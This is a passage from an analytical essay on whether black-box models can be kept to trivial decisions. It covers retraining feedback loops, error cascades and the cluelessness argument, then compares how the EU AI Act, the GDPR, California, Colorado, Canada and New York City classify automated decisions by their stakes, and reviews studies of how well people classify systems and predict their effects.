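Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the model's best setting, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

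If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app might do something similar if drivers filled every road it predicted would be clear and avoided every road it predicted would be busy.

The condition is not much help for a large recommender system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee is lost if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is that γ is greater than zero, which is generally untrue of deep networks. A company also does not know ε before release, because ε describes how people will respond to models they have not yet used. The theory assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same population, but people who have read a feed for five years may well respond differently from new users.

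Retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk. In its example, this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is certain to converge in that range, so it leads to the worst model available. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the stable model is close to the best one when ε is small. But "best" here refers only to having the lowest prediction error and doesn't measure whether users are better off.

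### Cascades

A small fault can also cause others. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes failures of recommender systems in which "several apparently trivial failures" build up into a serious one. It names poor data, poor design and too little oversight as the main causes. A person who checks data may label some of it wrongly, and the system then makes poor associations. Its recommendations may look suitable at first but lead the user to less and less useful material. The paper warns that in teaching software, a mistake about what to recommend or withhold can affect a student's progress in ways that are hard to detect or reverse.

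Their paper is a short statement of position without data or mathematics, but a simple formula shows what such a cascade requires. Suppose each round of training adds a new error of size s and carries over r times the error already there. After t rounds the error is

s(1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)).

If r is less than 1, this never exceeds s/(1 − r), the same formula as for an influence that wears off. If r is 1 or more, it grows without limit unless something outside the formula stops it.

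If s is 0.1% of recommendations, the error after two rounds is 0.195% when r = 0.95 and 0.205% when r = 1.05, a difference few tests could detect. After 50 rounds, the error is just under 2% when r = 0.95 and about 21% when r = 1.05. A short trial may therefore fail to distinguish a harmless system from one that will deteriorate badly, even if the trial measures the right thing.

Human checks should reduce r, because people can remove old errors before the next round of training. Kennedy and colleagues doubt these checks are reliable. They cite research on algorithmic decisions in which human overseers intervened correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals before the principles they were supposed to apply. But a person who catches half of the errors could still prevent a cascade. If r would otherwise be 1.05, removing half the accumulated error each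 round lowers it to about 0.53.

### Whether every decision has vast consequences

One might object that this reasoning proves too much, since any act may have enormous consequences. The philosopher James Lenman used a similar point against consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument, which starts from the claim that acts affecting which people come to exist plausibly have massive consequences that no one can foresee. Very many seemingly insignificant acts help cause such acts, so the consequences people can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

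A post that keeps someone reading for ten more seconds might change when a couple conceives, and so which child is born. If that were enough to make ranking posts important, then sorting letters and choosing moves in Go would be important too. No decision would be trivial, so the proposal would rule out every use of black-box models. Interpretable models and humans would be no safer, since their decisions affect the future in the same way.

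The usual reply is that effects nobody can foresee do not favour either option. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay that takes its title from Lenman's, argues that invisible high stakes do not change ordinary judgements of expected value. The ten seconds are as likely to lead to a better future as to a worse one, so they add nothing to the expected value of showing the post or leaving it out.

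Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts this for what she calls simple cases of cluelessness, where we have no evidence either way. In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction and argues that the problem is more serious than she thinks.

A feed's influence on an election is not a simple case, because there are definite reasons both for and against thinking that its ranking formula might favour one side. People can also investigate this influence, unlike the fate of distant descendants.

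*Clues for Consequentialists* makes a statistical argument in reply to Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if the consequences of one act are unknowable. The argument suits recommender systems particularly well because a ranking formula is such a pattern, applying one rule billions of times. Over N decisions, the total effect of a consistent tendency grows in proportion to N, while that of independent accidents grows only with the square root of N, so the tendency outweighs the accidents by more in larger systems.

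Before release, a company can also say roughly how many people the system will reach and how often, whether one model will serve them all, and whether the company will retrain that model on data the system produces.

A large number of decisions does not by itself show that the stakes are high, since a letter-sorting machine may also make millions. In the election example, the company would know that there were 10 billion choices but not that each had a one-in-a-million effect. If the effect were one in a trillion, the expected total would be a hundredth of a vote. To keep the total below ten votes, each choice would need an effect of less than one in a billion, and no test of a single choice could establish that. Someone would have to compare voters who saw the whole ranking with voters who did not, as randomised experiments on feeds try to do. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a very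 large shared system as not yet shown to be trivial, but not to conclude that it is harmful.

The models show what can happen but not how often it does, so they cannot settle the matter. Most of their numbers are assumptions. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that kept retraining its model, they started from real credit records but had to assume how applicants would respond. An average effect may also mislead, since the effects of different product changes can vary greatly in size.

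A further difficulty is that models of public opinion can produce polarisation in several ways. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large literature that treats people as relatively simple entities influencing one another. In some of these models, opinions polarise because people move away from those they disagree with. In others, people more readily accept arguments that suit them, or an algorithm chooses what they encounter. A public may therefore be polarised because of a harmful feed or for reasons unrelated to the feed.

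## How laws sort decisions by consequence

Legislators cannot test every system before deciding which rules it must meet, so they sort systems by something easier to establish than total stakes. The European Union's AI Act sorts them mainly by the provider's stated purpose. EU data protection law and rules in California and Colorado go by how much a decision affects a person, and the Canadian government scores its own systems with a questionnaire. Lawmakers can draw a line without measuring harm, so these texts are good evidence of where the line is, but not that systems above it do more harm than systems below it.

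None of these laws completely bars black boxes from important decisions. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. A company might meet that requirement with a deep network and good instructions. But anyone who wanted to restrict black boxes to trivial decisions would need a similar test of which decisions are important.

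### Listed purposes in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives opacity as one reason for the EU law. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office treated someone unfairly. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure that AI is involved for some others, and adds no rules for most systems.

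Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product regulated for safety, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. The second is when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

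Only the particular uses listed under each of these areas count. Under essential services, for example, the list includes judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and classifying emergency calls. The last of these would probably cover the program that listens for cardiac arrests, although Robbins thought the program could not cause harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest account of how to apply the list. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, there is no formal timetable for adopting them. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) put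 adoption at the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by late November.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must settle the class before selling the system or putting it into service. Adding a human reviewer does not change the purpose, so it does not by itself take a system off the list. The number of people affected does not matter either, so a program that ranks job applicants is on the list even if only a small bakery uses it.

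The list can also treat similar cases differently. A system that judges whether a person can repay a loan is high-risk, but one that judges a company is not. The European Commission would leave out a system that judges a company even when it also assesses an owner who is backing the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The list therefore covers a system that assesses someone for a car loan but not one that assesses a firm with 50 employees, even though refusing the firm credit may well do more damage.

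### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system performs one of four kinds of task. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
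| Improving finished human work | Polishing the style of a judgment | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in completed benefit decisions | Judging recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for such inconsistencies |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

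The reasoning behind the exemptions is that such tasks do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider only has to show that one of the four conditions applies, and the European Commission says there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a risk of harm. The exemptions therefore depend on the system's role and resemble Buijsman's proposal to keep opaque AI in supporting roles.

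The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of the Commission's official help service, describes a court that receives thousands of claims and uses a system to read each new one and sort it by type, such as contract or inheritance. This could count as helping a judge to research facts and law, which is a listed use. But the provider can claim an exemption because sorting is a narrow procedural task and also a preparatory one.

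If the same system also recommends whether the court should admit the claim, the provider loses the exemption unless the system makes only technical checks. This holds even if court staff later review every recommendation. Admissibility requires a substantive judgement, and a claim that fails at this stage goes no further. The distinction seems sensible, because a clerk can easily move an inheritance claim out of the contract pile, but someone whose claim the court refuses to hear may lose the case without any judge having considered it.

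The distinction is less convincing for transcripts. A system that only transcribes recordings of hearings is not on the list, so its provider does not need an exemption. The AI Act Service Desk accepts that inaccurate transcripts can affect fundamental rights, but the system's purpose is to record what people said, not to analyse it. A transcript that omits the word "not" from a witness's answer could still do more damage than a poor suggestion about which precedent to read.

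The Commission assesses small functions together when they contribute to one decision. One example is a system for repetitive cases that extracts facts, finds similar past judgments and drafts text for the new one. If the system only extracted and grouped the facts, it could be exempt as preparation. Together, the three functions may materially influence the outcome, so the provider must classify the system as a whole. This prevents a company from dividing a high-risk system into modules that each look harmless. No similar rule requires a provider to add up the effects of separate decisions, even if there are a billion of them.

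### Profiling and self-assessment

A system on the list is high-risk if it profiles people, whatever task it performs. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, interests, reliability or likely behaviour. Recording someone's age is not necessarily profiling, but using it to predict whether they will repay a loan would be. The Commission considers that a customs system does not profile people when it assesses a shipment's risk from its route and the traders involved, because it evaluates goods.

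A feed that predicts what each user will click on seems to meet this definition easily. But the rule only removes exemptions from systems already on the list, so a general recommender, which is not on it, can profile 100 million people without becoming high-risk.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6*, which reproduces the law, requires a provider that claims one to document its assessment beforehand, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider does not have to estimate how many people the system will reach or how much harm its errors could do.

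Self-assessment is weak because the company that decides whether the strict rules apply is the one that would pay to comply with them. Authorities can, however, re-examine a classification, order changes, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, and it calls registration crucial for supervision and public accountability. But a provider that concludes its system was never on the list does not have to register it, so the public register will not show which recommender systems their providers considered and ruled out.

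### Why general recommender systems are not on the list

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It applies only if people are directly exposed to the system's output, which excludes software for planning rallies or managing volunteers. The European Commission interprets the point as including influence on whether people vote at all. In section 3.8.2 of its draft on Annex III, it excludes general recommender systems that show political posts among other content, but acknowledges that they "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions."

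The exclusion follows from the word "intended". A company that runs a general feed usually wants people to keep using it and has no stated aim of changing votes. The actual result does not matter under point 8(b). A campaign chatbot designed to win votes is high-risk even if it persuades nobody, but a feed whose ranking gave one candidate the 10,000 votes in the earlier example would not be high-risk if its owner did not intend that effect.

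The same reasoning excludes software that only scans and tallies ballots, since it is meant to count votes, not influence them. Yet a fault that misread one party's ballots would change the result far more directly than any advertisement. Election officials can recount the paper ballots, which may make the risk tolerable, but the exclusion under point 8(b) does not depend on whether a recount is possible.

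Point 8(b) covers some systems that arrange content. The Commission's examples include recommender systems specialised in targeting political advertisements, and applications that ask voters for their opinions and suggest the closest party. A harder case is a general feed that its owner adjusts before an election to show more, or less, electoral content. The feed should fall under point 8(b) if the aim is to raise turnout, because turnout is part of voting behaviour, but probably not if the aim is to reduce angry arguments, even if the effect on turnout is the same.

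EPD had previously complained that requiring intention made it very hard to classify any election-related system as high-risk, and it welcomes the draft as broader and clearer than it expected. It still wants the Commission to state separately that recommenders tuned to promote or suppress electoral content are covered, and to include systems that analyse voter data, as Cambridge Analytica did, when their results are used directly in attempts to persuade voters.

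In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating text that would have covered feeds without requiring proof of intention. It would have added to the list AI that very large social media platforms use to recommend posts and other content from their users. EU law counts a platform as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The final Act does not include this item.

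Parliament's test would have been easy to apply beforehand, because a platform can count its users without knowing how its ranking affects them. The test used the number of people reached as a rough measure of the total stakes. That number can overstate the stakes for a very large platform with little influence on politics, or understate them for a smaller one that matters a great deal in one country. But a company's intentions are an even worse guide to how its system affects public opinion.

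The best defence of leaving feeds off the list is that other rules suit them better. Most of the high-risk requirements concern the design of a product and its use in particular decisions. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large platforms to assess risks to society. The EU starts with those assessments when examining AI that is part of such a platform. It also gives the Commission power to supervise this AI, citing the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms." EU lawmakers therefore consider total stakes when deciding who should supervise a system, but a provider does not have to consider them when classifying it.

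Total stakes can also matter when the Commission changes the list. It may add uses within the eight areas, and one of the criteria in Article 7 is whether the potential harm could affect many people. It must also review the list every year. Growing evidence about feeds could therefore lead to their inclusion, though only after they had been in use for years.

### General-purpose models and changed uses

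A general-purpose model has no single use to classify. The same chatbot can suggest a name for a cat, summarise a medical record and rank applicants for a job. Its developer cannot restrict it to trivial decisions by describing it as an everyday assistant, because customers choose how to use it.

The European Commission examines everything the provider publishes to determine a system's intended purpose. If the provider presents the system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude the listed ones, the Commission will treat those tasks as part of the intended purpose, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable, and the system will count as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product doing that work. For example, a chatbot would be high-risk if its terms forbid recruitment but its website shows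 a manager using it to compare CVs.

This rule is strict on paper. Companies must either meet the high-risk requirements or clearly restrict their products. For elections, the draft calls for effective safeguards, such as having a chatbot refuse to give voting advice or offer only neutral facts about parties and procedures. EPD infers that a general chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, but it says the rule is hard to find in the text and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough.

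The AI Act also has separate rules for the underlying models, based on what they can do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so regulators don't have to predict every use. But the threshold doesn't distinguish trivial uses from consequential ones, and a far smaller model could still do serious harm by ranking applicants badly.

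Article 25 covers customers who change a system's purpose. If an employer adapts a general writing assistant to rank job applicants, the system becomes high-risk and the employer takes on the duties of a provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

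A change in a system's effects does not trigger Article 25 if the purpose stays the same. BreezoMeter's air-quality reading had the same purpose during the California wildfires as on an ordinary day, and a feed keeps its purpose when it grows from 10,000 users to 100 million. The main advantage of classifying by purpose is that companies know how a system is classified before release, but the classification can stay the same even when the stakes become much higher.

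How the classes work in practice will not be clear for some time, because the European Union has postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard. Systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

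Companies and agencies that use certain listed systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for this assessment in November. The assessment comes after classification, so it cannot extend the rules to a system that the list leaves out.

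### Effects on the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

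Article 22 has no fixed list of qualifying decisions, so it can cover uses that legislators never thought of, but it is difficult to decide what counts as significant. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said to consider whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have prolonged or permanent effects, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

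The authorities applied this to targeted advertising, which Rudin and Carlson treat as a standard low-stakes use. They thought most advertisements would not qualify, including one for a mainstream fashion shop aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But they said the answer could change if, for example, an advertiser tracks people intrusively across websites and devices or uses what it knows about their vulnerabilities. Someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may take one and fall further into debt.

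This is a better test of advertising than Rudin and Carlson's. It can cover repeated advertisements as well as single ones, and it includes harm from correct predictions. But it is harder to apply in advance, because the company would have to know who is in difficulty and how they are likely to respond, and because the same software may place both the fashion advertisement and the one for the loan.

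The word "solely" also leaves a gap, since a company might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a model recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay loans, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

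The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, neither company might be answerable under Article 22, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. Under the ruling, whether producing an output counts as a decision depends on how much influence the output has in practice. An agency may therefore need to know how its customers use a score before it can tell whether Article 22 applies.

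A later case shows that a decision can qualify even if it looks minor. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check judged her a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the Court ruled that a person in her position must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Ten euros is a trivial sum, but the refusal rested on a judgement of her finances that other companies might also reach.

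Courts can also look at how small decisions add up for one person. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber significantly affected its drivers by automatically allocating rides and setting fares. A single ride makes little difference to a driver's income, but the system determines much of what he earns. A similar argument might apply to someone whose living depends on how a platform ranks her videos.

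It would be much harder to make this case for viewers. In the earlier example, a change to a feed led to the loss of 100,000 votes without significantly affecting any single user. Article 22 gives a right to each individual, so when an effect is important only in total, it is not obvious who could bring a claim.

Critics have long thought Article 22 too narrow. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that "significant" was vague and that some human involvement might easily take a decision outside the rule. The SCHUFA ruling partly resolves the second problem. Defenders can reply that the vagueness allowed courts to deal with credit agencies and ride allocation, neither of which Article 22 mentions. But it also means that a company may learn only from a judgment, years later, that its decisions were significant.

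### California and Colorado

American states have tried to make the effect test more predictable by combining it with a list. California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

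The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This requires more than signing a form, but unlike the AI Act, it makes a system's legal class depend on the quality of human review. A reviewer may also understand what a score of 640 means without knowing how a black box produced it.

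Advertising is the clearest borderline case. Earlier drafts of California's rules would have regulated profiling for behavioural advertising, but the final rules exclude advertising to consumers from the definition of a significant decision. Business groups had pressed for narrower rules because of the cost, while privacy and labour groups objected to the cuts. California's definition therefore covers a lender's decision to grant a high-interest loan but not an advertisement for the loan, even one that targets someone in financial trouble. The European authorities' guidance could cover both.

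Colorado's 2024 AI law used a similar list, adding insurance, legal services and essential government services. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone received one of these services or opportunities, or on its cost or terms. Because "substantial factor" included assisting a human decision, the law applied more broadly than California's. A program that scored tenants for a landlord could be high-risk in Colorado even if the landlord weighed each score against other evidence.

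Technology companies strongly opposed the law, and the governor signed it with reservations. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and legislators kept discussing whether to replace it. The 2024 text therefore shows which decisions Colorado first treated as consequential, but it may not reflect what businesses there must do now. A social media feed would not normally meet either state's test, because choosing the next post neither provides nor denies any of the listed services.

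### Canada's score

Since 2020, Canada's federal government has required its departments to score automated decision systems. Before using one to make or support an administrative decision about someone, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. It covers the system's purpose and data, the people affected, how long a decision's effects last, and how reversible they are. Departments must publish the results.

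The Canadian score rises with the stakes of the decision, and also if the algorithm is a trade secret or is difficult to interpret or explain. The AI Act's list and Article 22, by contrast, apply equally to a readable points system and a deep network. The Canadian approach is therefore closer to the proposal to restrict black boxes, although a department can offset the points for opacity with a low score elsewhere.

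The percentage of available points determines the level:

| Score | Level | Expected effect of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

A system may make the decision without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Requirements for explanation, outside review and approval also increase with the level.

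The immigration department, for example, placed its system for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II. The system identifies routine applications and can automatically find them eligible, but it does not refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether an eligible applicant may enter the country, and so can correct a wrongly favourable result. Applicants whose cases are not identified as routine may wait longer, however, and the effect could be substantial if these delays fall mainly on people from a few countries.

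A department can also earn points for precautions, such as consulting experts, testing data for bias and providing a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it may deduct 15% from its impact score. Suppose a system scores 58%, which puts it at Level III. With enough precautions the score becomes

58% × 0.85 = 49.3%,

which is Level II. The department no longer needs a person to make the final decision, although each decision affects people's lives as much as before. Precautions may well make errors less likely, but the final number combines the likelihood of errors with their seriousness, and a reader who sees only "Level II" cannot tell which of the two is low.

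The scoring system has advantages. Officials in different departments answer the same questions, the public can inspect their answers, and a system near a boundary is easy to recognise. The level definitions also mention effects on communities and ecosystems, not just one applicant's interests.

But the score's precision depends on answers that may be guesses. One question is whether the decisions have very high stakes, which an official would hope to learn from the assessment. The department that wants the system also answers the questions. The policy covers only the federal government's administrative decisions, so social media companies don't have to complete the questionnaire for their feeds.

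## How well people judge the size of a decision beforehand

Canada's questionnaire and the EU's self-assessment both rely on someone judging a system before anyone has used it. Some researchers have studied such judgements by asking people to sort AI systems into legal classes, and others by asking people to predict an effect and then measuring it. Sorting is probably the easier task, because legislators have already decided which uses matter and the person only has to apply their rule.

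### Sorting systems into the AI Act's classes

For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that takes users through the Act's classes one question at a time. It offers definitions, worked examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. The researchers tested it with 78 employees of one global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used it while the researchers watched, each classifying a system from their own work, such as software that looks for fights in live video from trains. The other 67 used it alone and then filled in a questionnaire.

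Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the same one, which asks whether EU product law requires an outside body to check the system or the product it belongs to. The Act refers to 20 product laws here, and the user has to know the scope and procedures of any that might apply. Someone who writes video software for trains, for example, is unlikely to know them.

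In the observed sessions, people were more confident when their system had a clear purpose. They often struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. This is a problem for any rule that classifies systems before release, when their functions are least settled. Several participants also misread the questions about prohibited practices. They considered possible misuse instead of the system's intended use, which often led them to the wrong class. This was a mistake about the law, but an estimate of a system's total stakes would need to include misuse.

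The study measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. The researchers saw several misclassifications but gave no error rate, and the 46 people who reported no difficulty may have made mistakes without noticing.

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, did measure accuracy, on a much smaller scale. They asked 16 people who worked in fields related to AI, seven of them with a legal background, to classify eight systems by risk. Four were obvious cases that the draft Act covered, including a spam filter and a chatbot. The other four, including a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push him to drive longer, came from publications that describe them as complicated. Each participant assigned each of four systems to one of four risk classes using only the relevant articles of the Act, and then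 classified the remaining four with a decision tree of 20 questions.

On the obvious cases, participants gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6%) without the tree and 23 out of 32 (71.9%) with it, so the tree's apparent benefit was two answers. Legal training helped somewhat. Without the tree, participants with a legal background were right 71.4% of the time and the others 61.1%.

The harder cases had no agreed answer, so the researchers measured how much participants agreed with one another. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and anything below 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Agreement on the harder cases was 0.23 without the tree and 0.09 with it. Even on the obvious cases, it was only 0.32 without the tree and 0.44 with it.

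The tree's first question was whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights or the EU's values, so people had to judge the stakes directly. Their answers to this question were one of the main points of disagreement. Everyone who used the tree to classify a system for recognising patients' emotions had read the same one-line description of it. Nearly half thought the system would not do significant harm and put it in the limited-risk class. The rest thought it might, and called it high-risk.

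The experiment had 16 participants and used a superseded draft of the Act, so it is weak evidence of how often providers will misclassify systems under the final version. It is better evidence that informed people can disagree widely about whether harm would be significant. The final Act still requires some judgements of this kind. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act leaves part of the assessment of concrete risk to providers and the organisations that use their systems, using often abstract criteria.

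### Systems that nobody could place

In March 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes AI in industry, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. The initiative applied drafts of the EU AI Act to 106 systems for ordinary business functions such as purchasing and customer service. It classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the remaining 42. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

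The doubts were often about boundaries, such as whether a program that predicts when a machine will need repair is part of that machine's safety equipment, or whether software that recommends which employee should do a task has allocated it. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten systems were unclear cases.

Marketing and sales systems were the easiest to classify, with 13 of 14 clearly low-risk. Yet companies use marketing software to decide what large numbers of people see. A system can be easy to classify only because the list of high-risk uses includes nothing like it.

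The appliedAI Initiative took its examples from public sources and was campaigning for clearer rules, so 40% is not a reliable estimate for AI systems in general. It also did its study before legislators added the four exemptions. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the adopted Act to 628 German start-ups and could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%). The final text may have removed many doubts, but the two studies also used different samples and methods. The institute used a language model to help classify the start-ups and considered only the riskiest use of each. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk.

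Software that classifies AI systems by risk seems to have more trouble with the lower-risk classes. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier performed well on prohibited and high-risk systems, which the Act describes explicitly. According to the paper, the Act's articles do not provide enough context to predict the two lower classes. The Act describes dangerous uses and treats most others as a remainder, so the class closest to "trivial" is the least defined.

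### Employers who judge their own case

A company that classifies its own product has more to gain from its answer than the participants in these studies did. New York City's law on hiring software gives some idea of the possible consequences. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

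The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. A tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered, so two employers can use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each says it uses the score.

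Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

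These numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might have reasonably concluded that its tool falls outside the law. It might also be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers do have a reason not to publish, because an audit that shows a racial disparity could help someone sue them. In a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months, but nobody knows how many the law required.

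The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the agency.

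All 32 companies had published something, so we cannot tell from the 17 potential violations how many other employers wrongly decided that the law did not cover them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain. The agency's approach may be changing, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from it in general.

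### Predicting what a change will do

Someone can put a system in the right legal class without knowing how large its effects will be. Internet companies have unusually good evidence on how well people predict effects, because they routinely show a change to a random group of users and compare them with users who still see the old version.

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes the best-known example, from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer saw that the code would take little work to write and ran a test. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an alert that usually indicates a bug, but the increase was real. The change earned Bing more than any earlier idea had. It raised revenue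 by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without harming the main measures of user experience.

One spectacular case does not show how often managers misjudge a change. The managers also had hundreds of proposals to rank, and giving one a low priority is not quite the same as predicting that it will have no effect. But Kohavi and Thomke report that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results, even though somebody thought each idea was worth testing. So people who know a product well are often wrong about whether a change will improve it, and by how much.

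*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examined a large set of experiments at Bing and estimated that the best 2% of ideas produced about 75% of the total gain. Most ideas did very little, and a few did far more than a bell curve would predict, a pattern statisticians call a fat-tailed distribution.

### Why "probably trivial" says little about the total
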